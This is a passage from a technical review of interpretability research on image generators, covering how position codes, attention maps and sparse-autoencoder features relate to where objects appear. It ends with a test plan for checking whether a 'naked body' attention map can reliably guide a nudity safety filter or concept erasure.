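| EVA02 | Rotation of queries and keys | 0.09 | −0.10 |

In DINOv2, a few channels show almost the same gradient whatever the picture contains, such as a rise from the centre to the edges or along a diagonal. If a channel were always high in the centre, its heatmap could look like a person detector to someone who tested it only on pictures with people in the centre.

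Removing the four most positional channels lowered R² only from 0.86 to 0.84 on the microscope images and from 0.89 to 0.88 on noise, so the other channels also carry position.

Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, removed much more of the position information by looking for combinations of channels with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a mixture of features, only a few of them active at once. In models that add a learned position vector, about 20 of the 3,840 features were tied to particular rows or columns. Setting these to zero in one model cut a probe's accuracy at naming a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while removing the same number of random features left it at 99.1%. Chance was 0.5%, so some position information remained.

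They also tested whether the models use this code. Moving the positional features between patches, without changing the picture, lowered image classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. A position code can also be causally important, so an effect on the output is not enough to identify an object representation.

### Do image generators have the same code?

These were recognition models, whereas the U-Nets in Stable Diffusion use no position embeddings in their attention layers. *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found negligible positional information in most of these layers' activations. The cross-attention queries showed no visible trace of it, even in the first block. The self-attention queries and keys were the exception. In a picture of a horse, those at a point on the neck resembled those in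 the nearby background more than those elsewhere on the neck.

This makes it less likely that the foreground probe was only reading coordinates. But Meng and colleagues judged the activations mainly by looking at colour pictures of them, mostly from Stable Diffusion XL, and did not try to predict coordinates. A linear probe can easily use a position code that is too faint to see in such a picture. A U-Net can also get position from the padding in its convolutional layers.

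Diffusion transformers such as Flux do receive position explicitly. They use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the patch's row and column. Text tokens all get the coordinates (0, 0), so they are not rotated. This could give a word's heatmap a shape even if the picture had none. Take a query and a key that are both (1, 0), and suppose that each row turns the query by 0.5 radians. The dot product in row i is then

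score = cos(0.5 × i)

which is 1, 0.88, 0.54 and 0.07 for rows 0 to 3. The map fades down the picture although every row has identical content. Real attention heads combine many rotations at different speeds, and training can compensate for them, so the actual pattern is hard to predict. A researcher can measure it by averaging a word's maps over many pictures with no relevant object.

In *Personalize Anything for Free with Diffusion Transformer*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a diffusion transformer a reference picture as extra tokens. They found that attention between matching positions in the reference and the new image was 723% higher than in a U-Net. When they gave the reference tokens other coordinates, the new image almost stopped attending to them.

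They conclude that diffusion transformers keep content and position separate, because reference tokens without a position code could also rebuild the subject in another part of the picture. That may be true of the tokens they used, but activations deeper in the network could still carry position. DINOv3 also uses rotary encoding, and Pawlowsky and colleagues found that its channels became more positional from layer to layer. Mannes and colleagues turned off the position code in the first six layers of the rotary models they studied, and later layers partly rebuilt it.

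EVA02's R² of 0.09 shows that rotary encoding doesn't always leave a strong code for position in the final activations. The training method seems to matter too. None of these experiments fitted a coordinate probe to Flux, so it's unclear how much positional information a probe could recover there.

### Recognising a word from its map

All these probes use activations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, instead trained classifiers on attention maps. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a red car" and "a dog standing in the park", with ten colours, ten animals and 200 seeds for each. A two-layer classifier then had to identify the colour or animal word from that word's attention map.

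Average accuracy over the 16 attention layers was about 94% for animals and 87% for colours, compared with 10% for guessing. Liu and colleagues conclude that the maps contain semantic features of the word as well as weights. But the classifier could have distinguished the animals by their outlines, because a giraffe and a dog have different shapes, and this would work just as well if the maps only traced the animals.

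Telling colours apart is more surprising because an orange car and a blue car can have the same shape. But the colour words have different keys, so their maps may differ in overall strength. If "orange" gets a weight of 0.3 all over the car and "blue" gets 0.2, a classifier can tell them apart without using shape or position. Rescaling every map to the same mean and range would test this.

The classifier also had to name the colour from the maps for other words in the same prompts. Its accuracy, averaged over the full results that Liu and colleagues published, was about 12% for "a" and about 32% for "car". The text encoder mixes some information about the colour into its representation of "car", which could explain the difference.

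In the most demanding test, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on coloured cars and tested it on 100 kinds of coloured object. Its accuracy was about 50%, well above chance but much lower than on cars, and varied greatly between layers. Part of what it had learned was therefore specific to cars. Hewitt and Liang found that classifiers with a hidden layer, like these, are good at memorising, but Liu and colleagues did not report a control task with random labels.

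### Training on one half of the frame

The same idea can distinguish an object representation from a position code if the test changes the object's position instead of its kind. A researcher could train a linear probe on figures in the left half of the frame and test it on figures in the right half. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg did not report such a test.

The training set should contain only cells from the left half, with figures spread evenly across it. If it also included the right half, where these pictures contain no figures, every cell there would be labelled background, and the probe would learn to predict background on the right even if the activations represented people well. The test pictures should use new prompts and seeds, and the score should count only cells in their right half.

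A probe that relies on position may still give an answer in the held-out right half of the image, because a code that rises steadily from left to right keeps rising there. When Pawlowsky and colleagues held out whole vertical or horizontal regions, their coordinate probes did about as well as before. The researcher therefore has to check whether the predicted outline fits the figure, using the average silhouette for the right half as a control. The table gives invented scores, including a Dice of 0.45 for that silhouette.

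| Dice on the left | Dice on the right | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.82 | The probe uses a representation of the figure that works in both halves |
| 0.84 | 0.45 | It uses position, or features that differ between the halves |
| 0.84 | 0.65 | It uses a mixture of the two |

Swapping the halves and repeating the test would show whether one side is harder. Left and right are a better choice than centre and edge, because Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* that CLIP models recognise objects less well away from the centre. For closer control, the researcher could use their method of pasting the same object, at the same size, into different cells of a textured background. Adding noise to these pictures and running one denoising step would give activations for pictures that differ only in the object's position.

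Passing the test would still not show that the generator uses the representation. To test that, the researcher could repeat the mask-shifting experiment with the probe trained on the left half, to try to move a figure to the right. If the figure appeared there, a position code would be a much less likely explanation, because the probe would not have been trained on any right-hand cells. Also changing the mask's outline, from a standing person to a seated one, would test whether the model can draw a new shape or only move the old one.

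## What happens when attention or features are moved to another place?

The mask-shifting experiment moved foreground objects in general, but a researcher can test a particular concept by moving a word's attention, or an internal feature linked to the word, to another part of the picture. This can show what the attention or feature does in a new place, which silencing a head can't. If the feature for "person" carries the concept, activating it on the right of a beach scene should produce a person there, with a size and pose that suit the new place. If the layout is memorised, either nothing new should appear or the old figure should come back in its old place.

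### Moving an attention map

*Prompt-to-Prompt* (Hertz et al., 2022) changes a word in the prompt but reuses the attention maps from the original run, so that the new object appears in the old layout. To move objects rather than edit them in place, *Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance* (Chen, Laina and Vedaldi, 2023) makes the attention maps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fit a box that the user draws.

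Their simpler method, forward guidance, overwrites the map of a chosen word:

new weight at place u = (1 − λ) × old weight at u + λ × g(u) × sum of the old weights over all places

Here g is a smooth patch over the box, with values that add up to 1, and λ is 0.8. The map from the beach example, 0.88, 0.50, 0.12, adds up to 1.50. If the box covers only the place on the right, the new map is 0.18, 0.10, 1.22. The sum is still 1.50, but the last value is above 1, so the method rescales the weights across the tokens at each place.

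Backward guidance changes the latent grid instead of the map. It calculates how badly the map fits the box:

E = (1 − weight inside the box / total weight)²

In the example, 0.12 of the total weight of 1.50 lies inside the box, a share of 0.08, so E is 0.85. The gradient of E shows how to change the grid so that more of the weight falls inside the box. The method makes five such changes at each of the first 10 denoising steps.

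Chen and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 prompts from VISOR, a benchmark that asks for two objects in a stated spatial relation.

| Method | Both objects present | Relation correct when both are present |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 27.4% | 59.8% |
| Forward, on the chosen words | 25.9% | 90.7% |
| Forward, also on the start and end markers | 27.6% | 95.0% |
| Backward | 38.8% | 96.9% |
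| Backward, with selected initial noise | 43.7% | 96.9% |

Forward guidance changes only attention, so the rise from 59.8% to 90.7% is good evidence that attention maps can steer an object's position. Backward guidance is weaker evidence because it changes the grid itself, so the object could move for reasons unrelated to the map.

Neither result shows that a word's map determines the object's position when no one intervenes. The boxes specified where the object should go, so the experiment shows only that the model can follow them. The researchers' analysis suggests that several things influence position. When they tried to move "two climbers", forward guidance failed because the maps for "climbing" and "a" did not match the new box. The end markers' maps covered the main objects and the start marker's map covered the background, which explains why including these markers helped. Choosing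 an initial noise that already suited the boxes also helped.

The control is also fairly coarse. On captions from COCO, a standard photo dataset, backward guidance raised the average precision for placing objects in their boxes from 19.2 to 35.7, although an overlap of only 0.3 counted as a hit. GLIGEN, a generator with extra layers trained to follow boxes, scored 62.8.

Chen and colleagues applied backward guidance to a model personalised to a particular dog. Boxes of different proportions changed the dog's position, posture and orientation, but it remained recognisably the same dog. A model with spatial overfitting, which had memorised a rigid outline, should not be able to do this. However, the evidence is a few example pictures, and the researchers did not try to move any confirmed copies.

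### Switching on features

In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator that draws a picture in one pass. They found units that were active wherever a picture showed a door, then switched them on in other places. This could add a door to the wall of a building, but not to the sky. The effect depended on the surroundings, which fits a network that combines the feature with the scene.

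Researchers now usually look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Mannes and colleagues used to find position features. One common version computes:

z = the k largest entries of ReLU(W(x − b)), with all other entries set to 0

reconstruction of x = Fz + b

Here x contains the activations at one place, and z contains the strength of each feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to 0. Training adjusts W, F and b so that the reconstruction is close to x. Each column of F is one feature's direction, so a researcher can switch a feature on at a chosen place by adding its column to the activations there. The strengths of one feature across all places also form a heatmap.

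Surkov and colleagues had applied this method to SDXL Turbo, which can generate a picture in a single step. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to see how the features change over a 50-step run. They trained separate autoencoders for the start, middle and end of the run, each representing 1,280 activations as a mixture of 5,120 features. They labelled a feature with an object's name if its heatmap overlapped that kind of object with an IoU above 0.5.

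Tinaz and colleagues could predict the objects' masks in the finished picture from the features at the first step, with a mean IoU of about 0.26. These features came from the middle of the U-Net, where the grid has only 8 × 8 places. The team did not compare the score with that of an average silhouette, so some of it may reflect location priors. A few features were active only in certain corners or along the edges of the picture, whatever it contained. The team suspects that these are by-products of training the autoencoder.

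The researchers tried to move an object by adding its features in one quarter of the picture and subtracting them everywhere else. They tested ten kinds of object and all four quarters, and used a segmentation model to check where the object's centre ended up.

| Point in the run | Object in the requested quarter | Strength setting |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 4,000 |
| Middle | 35% | 400 |
| End | 23% | 1,000 |

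Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The strength setting was ten times higher at the start than in the middle, which may explain part of the difference. But the setting was also higher at the end than in the middle, yet the success rate was lower, so timing seems to matter too.

When the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left midway through the run, the book stayed where it was, and a teacup at the top left turned into a book. By then the layout was apparently settled, but the feature could still change which object appeared in a given place.

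They also added a feature for a cartoon look across the whole picture. Adding it in the middle of the run made the picture more cartoonish, but adding the closest matching feature at the start rearranged the composition without producing the style. A change in layout after an early intervention therefore doesn't show that the feature carries information about layout. Testing for that requires a specific prediction, such as a particular object appearing in a particular quarter of the picture.

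Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, tested single features on newer diffusion transformers. They covered an object with a mask and added one feature's direction d, scaled to length 1, at every place inside it:

new activations = old activations + ρ × R × d

R is the typical size of the activations at that step, so ρ gives the strength of the intervention relative to normal activity. The benchmark has 1,000 cases, such as making a table look wooden or a dress red. The researchers scored each case by how much closer the masked region came to a description of the target. For comparison, they used the full difference in activations between a normal run and a run with the target in the prompt. In the three generators tested, the best single features achieved 86%, 78% and 86% of the gain from this full difference. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the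 best strength for each case using the same score they report.

This is good evidence that one feature can carry an attribute such as a colour and apply it in a chosen place. It is weak evidence about outlines, because the mask came from an object already there.

Xu and colleagues also distinguish what activates a feature from what adding it does. They choose each feature by looking at the image patches that activate it most, but changes outside the mask depend on what the feature's direction adds to the network. A heatmap shows only where a feature is active, so two features with the same body-shaped heatmap could have quite different effects if moved.

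Suppressing a feature can show which parts of a picture depend on it. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one autoencoder for four blocks and all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion XL, and subtracted a concept's features during generation. When they suppressed a horse or a motorcycle, something related, such as a person, could take its place, often with the same shape or position. When they removed a green truck, the truck disappeared but the green remained in the background where the truck had been.

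Lei and Yao explain this by saying that the layout forms early and persists while the content changes. Their examples suggest that a figure's outline can remain after the features of its concept are suppressed. A body-shaped patch might therefore mark a place in the layout that "person" merely fills. That place could come from the noise, the rest of the prompt or a memorised picture. Lei and Yao do not report how often a replacement kept the old shape. One feature was also active on the bodies of horses, cats and dogs, so some of the shape may belong to four-legged animals in general and remain because the suppressed features were too narrow.

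### A traced mechanism for spatial relations

These interventions show that features can affect position or content, but they do not show how a prompt normally determines where an object appears. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) traced that process in small models they trained from scratch.

The training set had 10,000 pictures, each showing two different shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background. The shapes were circles, squares and triangles. A program chose their positions at random and then wrote a caption to match, such as "red square is above blue circle". The captions covered eight directions in various wordings and left out each colour word half the time. Because the positions were random, no caption went with a fixed layout.

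Wang and colleagues compared several text encoders. T5 is a pretrained language model whose vector for each word also reflects the rest of the sentence. The simplest alternative gave every word a fixed random vector and added a code for its place in the sentence. Without that code, the generator would receive the same set of vectors for "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square". When the researchers left the code out, only about 21% of pictures showed the correct relation.

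To find the heads involved, they grouped the places in the image by object and the prompt tokens by role, and averaged each head's attention between groups. In the model with random vectors, two heads stood out, and they seem to work in this order:

1. Head 8 in layer 2 connects places in the image with relation words such as "above". It is active from the first step, when the grid contains only noise.
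2. The head writes a mark, which the researchers call a tag, into the part of the grid where the first object should go.
3. Head 3 in layer 4 makes the tagged places attend to the word for the first object's shape, mainly at steps 4 to 8 of 14.
4. It writes the features of that shape into those places, and denoising turns them into the object.

The map for "above" can have a shape before any object exists because each place has a position code. The head computes

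score of place p for relation r = (query from p's position code) · (key from r)

Suppose the query is 1 in the top row, 0 in the middle and −1 at the bottom, and the key for "above" is 2. The scores are then 2, 0 and −2, a smooth gradient that is highest at the top. A key of −2 for "below" reverses the gradient. In the real model, the map for "below and right" was the sum of the maps for "below" and "right".

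Such a map can't be tracing an object, because no object exists yet, and it doesn't look like one either. A researcher who searched only for body-shaped patches would miss the attention head that determines where the body goes.

Wang and colleagues tested these steps by removing individual heads' attention to particular words. When they removed head 8's attention to the relation words, the share of pictures with the correct relation fell from 67% to 33%. Removing head 3's attention to the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Doing the same to other heads had little effect. But 33% is still well above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions, so the model probably has other ways of using the relation.

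They also moved the tag by combining head 8's output with plain position codes and giving the result to head 3 in place of the real image activations. The tagged places then attended to "square", a pattern that was weak without the tag. This supports the link between the heads, although the test measured attention and did not generate a picture.

The model with T5 used a different mechanism. Hiding the relation word from the generator had little effect, but hiding the word for the second shape lowered the accuracy of both shapes and relations by 50%. T5 had already mixed the relation into that word's vector. Wang and colleagues estimated that the relation accounted for about 12% of the variation in the vector, and about 21% after the generator's first processing of the text.

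They could then move objects by arithmetic on word vectors. For the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they subtracted the part for "lower left" from the vector for "square" and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours. This is close to the ideal test, because it changes the stated relation and nothing else in the prompt.

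The mechanism in the T5 model was also fragile. The table gives the share of pictures with the correct relation in the largest version of each model. CLIP is the text encoder used in early versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Text encoder | Wording used in training | With "the" before the second object |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| T5 | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| CLIP | 75.9% | 78.2% |

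Adding "the" changed T5's vector for the second shape in a way that resembled a change of relation. On average, the first object ended up about 34 pixels to the left of the second in pictures 128 pixels wide, although the prompts covered all eight directions equally.

This result complicates the word-removal test. In the T5 model, removing the encoding of "above" from the generator's input would wrongly suggest that the relation has no effect on the layout, because the information arrives through another word. The heatmap for "square" may also reflect positional information from "above". Conclusions about one generator therefore may not apply to another with a different text encoder.

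Wang and colleagues provide the most complete evidence of a route from the meaning of a prompt to an object's position. However, their shapes had fixed outlines and sizes, and the background was empty, so the models never had to adapt a shape to its surroundings. The evidence from PixArt-Sigma, a large pretrained model, is much weaker. It placed objects reasonably well for only 8 of 30 pairs, and the researchers identified three likely heads from its weights but did not report silencing them.

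### When an intervention comes too late

An object may fail to move just because the intervention came too late. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* measured how late a change of prompt can still affect the picture. The researchers started with a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and partway through generation added a concept, as in "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then checked whether the concept appeared in the picture. They tested the switch at every step, for about 800 combinations of concept and context in five generators.

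Switches that changed the weather, season, style or time of day had to come early in the run. Age and gender usually settled around the middle, and accessories later. If time runs from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, a switch at 0.41 still added an accessory in half the cases in Stable Diffusion XL. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, that point came earlier, at 0.53. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which both use a newer method called rectified flow, generally settled these attributes earlier than the other models.

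The scene also affected how early a concept had to be added. A horse had to be added to a living room earlier than a cat did, and a person in medical scrubs had to be added earlier on a street than in a hospital. *GAN Dissection* found a similar pattern with doors, which were also harder to insert where they didn't belong. A semantic mechanism would produce this, but so would a strong prior about which things appear together. The study checked only whether the concept was present, not where the horse stood or whether its shape suited the room.

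A failed move is evidence of a memorised layout only if the same intervention, at the same step and in the same model, moves ordinary objects. Otherwise, a layout that settled normally will look memorised.

### Changes elsewhere in the picture

Moving a feature often changes the image outside the chosen place too. Xu and colleagues measured changes outside the mask with LPIPS. With their better feature-selection method, the average change ranged from 0.153 to 0.176 in SANA-Sprint, a one-step generator, and from 0.230 to 0.255 in the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was made. It was only about 0.05 in Nitro-1-PixArt, another one-step generator.

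These averages don't show what changed. Some changes may be appropriate to the edit. If a person moves to the right side of a beach, their shadow and reflection in the wet sand should move too. Other changes may be a disturbance that spreads through the network regardless of content, like the green that remained after the truck had gone.

Distance from the edit could help distinguish a disturbance that only spreads spatially from changes that depend on meaning. The spatial disturbance should weaken with distance, while changes that depend on meaning should affect related content even far away. A researcher could measure how much related and unrelated content in the rest of the picture changes at different distances. If the reflection changes by 0.20 both near the edit and far from it, while plain sand changes by 0.20 nearby and 0.02 far away, the reflection is probably responding to the figure.

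The comparison needs care because related things, such as a person and their shadow, are often close together, and because attention can carry a disturbance across the whole picture in one step. Repeating the test with an unrelated feature of the same strength would show how far a meaningless disturbance travels in that model.

### Could forced activations create the behaviour?

All these experiments put the network into a state that it might never reach by itself. A feature at many times its normal strength may move an object even if the model normally places objects differently. Tinaz and colleagues needed very high strengths for reliable control at the start of a run. They suggest this is because information bypasses the altered block through skip connections and through the part of each step that runs without the prompt. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the feature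 controls position at its normal strength.

Another possible explanation comes from work on the initial noise, where Ban and colleagues' hand-made trigger patches attracted objects although they contained no concept. A very strong feature in one quarter of the picture might likewise act as a disturbance that attracts whatever the prompt names. Tinaz and colleagues compared their results with a 25% guessing rate, which doesn't rule this out. A better control would keep the prompt "an apple in a basket" but add the features for "car" in the chosen quarter, at the same strength. If the apple still moved there, the effect would not depend on the apple features.

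Researchers can also keep a feature's strength within its normal range. If a feature for "person" has a strength between 0 and 6 in nearly all ordinary pictures, a figure that moves at a strength of 5 is much better evidence than one that moves only at 60. Xu and colleagues take a step in this direction by using R to tie the intervention to the usual size of the activations. In one of their examples, doubling ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 brought the region no closer to its target but nearly doubled the change outside it.

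Another option is to copy activations from a normal run in which the person already stands on the right. The network produced those values itself, although it may never have combined them with the rest of the new scene.

The objection is weaker when an experiment also removes the feature from an otherwise unmodified run. Wang and colleagues removed head 8, which was already producing its gradient without intervention, and relation accuracy roughly halved. Tinaz and colleagues added features in one quarter of the image while subtracting them elsewhere, so their result doesn't show which change moved the object. Running the subtraction alone, at normal strength, would show whether the object stays in its original place without the feature.

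## How would a body silhouette in an attention map be tested from start to finish?

Suppose a safety team looks at an image generator's map for "naked body" and sees a standing outline near the middle of the frame. The team wants to build a filter that uses the map to decide which part of each picture to alter. If the outline is the same in every picture, the filter will miss a body lying near the edge and alter a clothed person who happens to stand in the middle.

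The evidence the team needs depends on how it plans to use the map. For a filter that alters a region of the image, the map only has to trace bodies in every position and pose. If the team wants to disable the attention heads or features behind the map, it also needs evidence that they help produce the body.

### How safety methods use these maps

Several recent methods already act on such maps. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) treats strong attention between unsafe words and body regions as a warning sign and computes a new attention map that weakens this link. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) stores internal activations from unsafe pictures and compares them with each patch of the picture being generated. It collects the patches that are similar enough into a mask and intervenes only there.

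Kil, Nam and colleagues describe their procedure most fully, in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. A separate check first decides whether the picture as a whole is heading towards unsafe content. The method then computes attention maps for phrases such as "naked body", using keys that have no influence on the picture, so these maps can only trace. It rescales each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and turns each value A into a mask weight:

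weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (A − β)))

A second map, made from example images, can raise the weight but not lower it. The mask then controls how strongly the method pushes each location away from "naked body" and towards "clothed body".

For nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, β is 0.10, so the hottest place gets a weight of almost 1 and the coldest still gets 0.27. Because of the rescaling, even a picture without a body has a hottest place.

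On four sets of prompts designed to produce nudity, the method raised the share of pictures that a vision-language model judged safe from 25.2–64.1% to 84.2–97.4%, with partial exposure counted as safe. But these scores are little evidence that the mask is in the right place. When Kil and colleagues raised the guidance strength from its usual 20 to 100, at least 96.7% of the pictures still counted as safe. At that strength, even the coldest place gets a push of about 27, which is more than the hottest place normally gets.

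They also tested removing each map separately. Across seven kinds of harmful content, the average safety rate fell from 73.6% to 65.7% without the text map and to 65.0% without the image map. They did not compare the maps with the true regions or report results for a uniform or shifted mask. Moving the mask by half the frame would be an easy control. If the safety rate hardly changed, the outline would be contributing little to safety.

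### The tests in order of cost

The team can start with tests that only need generated pictures or single denoising steps. Searching for near-copies needs the training pictures, and the last two tests need changes inside the network. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Semantic route | Memorised layout | Location prior | Initial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many seeds, same prompt | Place and pose vary and suit each scene | The same outline returns in the same place | Bodies favour one area, with varied outlines | The place changes with the seed |
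| Mirrored or shifted scene | The patch moves with the body | A fixed patch stays in its old place | The patch moves but may weaken outside the usual area | The patch moves with the body |
| New word, same starting grid | The new object has a place and shape that suit it | The old outline persists, or the whole composition disappears | The new object appears in its own usual area | The new object appears where the body was |
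| Same word, shifted starting grid | The body suits whatever scene results | The body stays where it was | The body stays in its usual area | The body moves by the same distance as the grid |
| Search for near-copies | No close match in both outline and place | One picture, or a group of near-copies, matches both | Many unrelated pictures share the area but not the outline | No close match in both outline and place |
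| Head ablation | Bodies change under many different prompts | Only prompts that call up the copied picture change | The preference for one area may weaken under many prompts | Another object may fill the same place |
| Insertion elsewhere | A body appears and suits its new surroundings | Nothing appears, or the old figure returns | Insertion works best in the usual area | Unrelated features attract the object equally well |

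For the second test, the team mirrors a finished picture, adds some noise, runs one denoising step and reads the map. The figure has to be well off centre, because mirroring hardly moves a central one. This test can reveal a fixed patch in the map, but it can't rule out copying in the picture, because a map that traces a copied figure will also move when the figure does.

The team can test the picture itself by shifting the initial noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the noise grid has 64 columns, and the team can move each one 16 places to the right, wrapping those that pass the edge around to the left. The noise keeps the same values, but any trigger patch is now 16 columns further along, or 128 pixels in the finished picture. If the body also moves by about 128 pixels, the noise probably determined its position. The rest of the scene may have moved as well, so the team should check whether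 the body moved relative to the beach or along with it.

It's also worth running the whole plan on models with deliberately planted layouts first, to learn how often each test is wrong.

### The shift test with invented numbers

Shifting a figure by known distances gives a more precise result than mirroring it. The team cuts a figure out of a picture, fills the gap, and pastes the figure back at columns 16, 32 and 48 of the 64-column grid. It adds noise to each version, runs one denoising step and finds the centre of the map, which is the average column weighted by the map's values. The slope of the best-fitting line shows how far the map moves for each column that the body moves:

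slope = sum of (x − mean x)(y − mean y) / sum of (x − mean x)²

Here x is the column of the body and y is the centre of the map. The map centres in this table are invented.

| | Body at 16 | Body at 32 | Body at 48 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 18 | 32 | 46 | 0.875 |
| Map B | 30 | 32 | 34 | 0.125 |

For map A, the distances from the mean are −16, 0 and 16 for the body and −14, 0 and 14 for the map. The slope is (224 + 0 + 224) / (256 + 0 + 256), or 448/512, which is 0.875. Map B's distances are −2, 0 and 2, so its slope is 64/512, or 0.125.

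The difference strongly affects the filter. If the body and the patch are both 12 columns wide and the body is at column 16, the patch in map A covers 10 of the body's 12 columns, while the patch in map B covers none.

A high slope rules out a fixed outline, because the outline's centre would stay in the same column wherever the body was, giving a slope of 0. But a high slope doesn't show that the map causes anything. The team chose where to put the body, so a map that only traced it would also have a slope close to 1.

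A low slope may mean either that the patch is fixed or that it follows the body perfectly while most of the map's weight lies in a faint, even background. If 87.5% of the weight is spread evenly around column 32 and the rest is on a body at column 16, the centre is 0.875 × 32 + 0.125 × 16 = 30, as in map B. The team should therefore subtract the background before calculating the centre, or track the map's peak as well as its centre.

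The slope also doesn't measure shape. A standing outline that slides along with a seated person would have a slope of 1 and still cover the wrong places. The team can repeat the test with seated and lying figures and measure how well the patch overlaps each one, compared with the average silhouette. Testing clothed figures in the same positions would show how often the filter acts on harmless pictures. This comparison needs the map's original values, because rescaling every map to a maximum of 1 would give a harmless figure the same peak value as an unsafe one.

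If the patch follows bodies in all these cases and attention stays low on clothed figures, a team that only wants a filter can stop testing here. Otherwise, the team can run a separate detector on the finished picture.

### Searching for the source

A team that suspects copying can look for training pictures with the same outline in the same place. The team can use a segmentation model to outline the people in training pictures, then rank the outlines by their overlap with the patch. Unlike a whole-image comparison, this works even if the background is new.

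In a large collection, some outlines will match by chance. One way to estimate how many is to search again with the patch mirrored. If the original search returns 40 close matches and the mirrored search returns 38, the 40 matches are very weak evidence of memorisation. This control fails if the engineers mirrored pictures during training. A group of matches that share a background as well as the outline would be much stronger evidence.

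### Suppressing what the map points to

If the team wants to remove the concept from the model, it has to show that the located parts affect the picture. In FLUX, for example, Zhang and colleagues removed nudity from example pictures by silencing about 5% of the heads. In *PEAK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar with internal features and counted the results on a much larger set of prompts.

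They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,280 features on one cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To find the features linked to nudity, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts with the help of a language model, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman" with the same style instructions. They scored each feature separately for the two sets:

score = average strength over all denoising steps × share of steps at which the feature is among the strongest

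They kept the seven features that scored high for the nude prompts and low for the matched ones. In their example heatmaps, these features were active on the relevant parts of the body. They then fine-tuned the generator for 100 steps to push these features towards zero, with a penalty for changing other features.

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues generated one picture for each of 4,703 prompts and ran NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. Detections fell from 582 to 6 after fine-tuning on the selected features. After fine-tuning on seven random features, there were 619, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the fall. It did make the model somewhat harder to attack, though. Out of 1,000 prompts designed to bring the nudity back, 965 succeeded on the original model, 470 after fine-tuning on random features, and 8 after fine-tuning on the selected ones.

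A low count of nudity detections can also come from ruined pictures. When Jiang and colleagues dropped the penalty that protects the other features, detections fell to 0, but the score for how well pictures match ordinary captions fell from 26.63 to 16.64. With the penalty, that score was 26.46, so the damage to ordinary pictures seems small. Kil and colleagues found a similar problem with an older erasure method, RECE. On 79 prompts, none of its pictures showed full nudity, but 45.6% contained no person. The team should therefore count both nudity detections and pictures that still show a clothed person.

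Jiang and colleagues also set smaller sets of features to zero, grouped by the body part that the features' heatmaps seemed to mark. The table shows the number of detections for each part.

| Features set to zero | Armpits | Belly | Breasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| Two armpit features | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| One belly feature | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| Three breast features | 38 | 52 | 7 |
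| All six | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Each group had its largest effect on the part that its heatmap marked, which is good evidence that these heatmaps are informative. But the groups also affected other parts. For example, zeroing the breast features also reduced armpit detections by 67% and belly detections by 61%. This may be because the model drew clothes, which cover several parts at once, or because the features represent the whole upper body.

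These counts don't record where the bodies were, so they can't distinguish a semantic route from a memorised layout. The autoencoder also used more features near the centre of the picture than in most of the surrounding area, so position is worth checking. The team could run the shift test on each selected feature's heatmap, then compare pictures from the same seeds before and after suppression. If a clothed person remains in the same place and pose, the features control nudity more than layout. Similarly, in Jiang and colleagues' examples of violence, suppressing the features removed much of the blood but left the people and the scene largely unchanged.

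The last test is to add the nudity features to another part of the picture, at a strength they reach in normal runs, and to repeat this with unrelated features as a control. If a body appears only with the nudity features, and its pose suits its new surroundings, that would be the best evidence of a semantic mechanism from any of the tests in this plan.

### How many seeds and prompts?

Pictures from one prompt tend to resemble one another, so extra seeds are less informative than extra prompts. If slopes vary between prompts with a standard deviation of a, and between seeds within a prompt with a standard deviation of b, then the standard error of the average slope is

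√(a² / number of prompts + b² / total number of pictures)

Suppose a, the standard deviation between prompts, is 0.15 and b, the standard deviation between seeds for the same prompt, is 0.30. Suppose also that the team can generate 200 pictures, each with the figure pasted at several columns. With 10 prompts and 20 seeds each, the standard error is 0.052. With 40 prompts and 5 seeds each, it is 0.032. The second design estimates the average better, but a recurring outline is easier to see with many seeds, so the team should also run 20 or more seeds on any prompt that looks suspicious.

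The team needs more pictures to detect rare failures. If none of 60 independent pictures shows a fixed outline, the true rate could still be about 5%, because at that rate a set of 60 would contain no failures about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). To lower this limit to 1%, the team needs about 300 pictures without a fixed outline.

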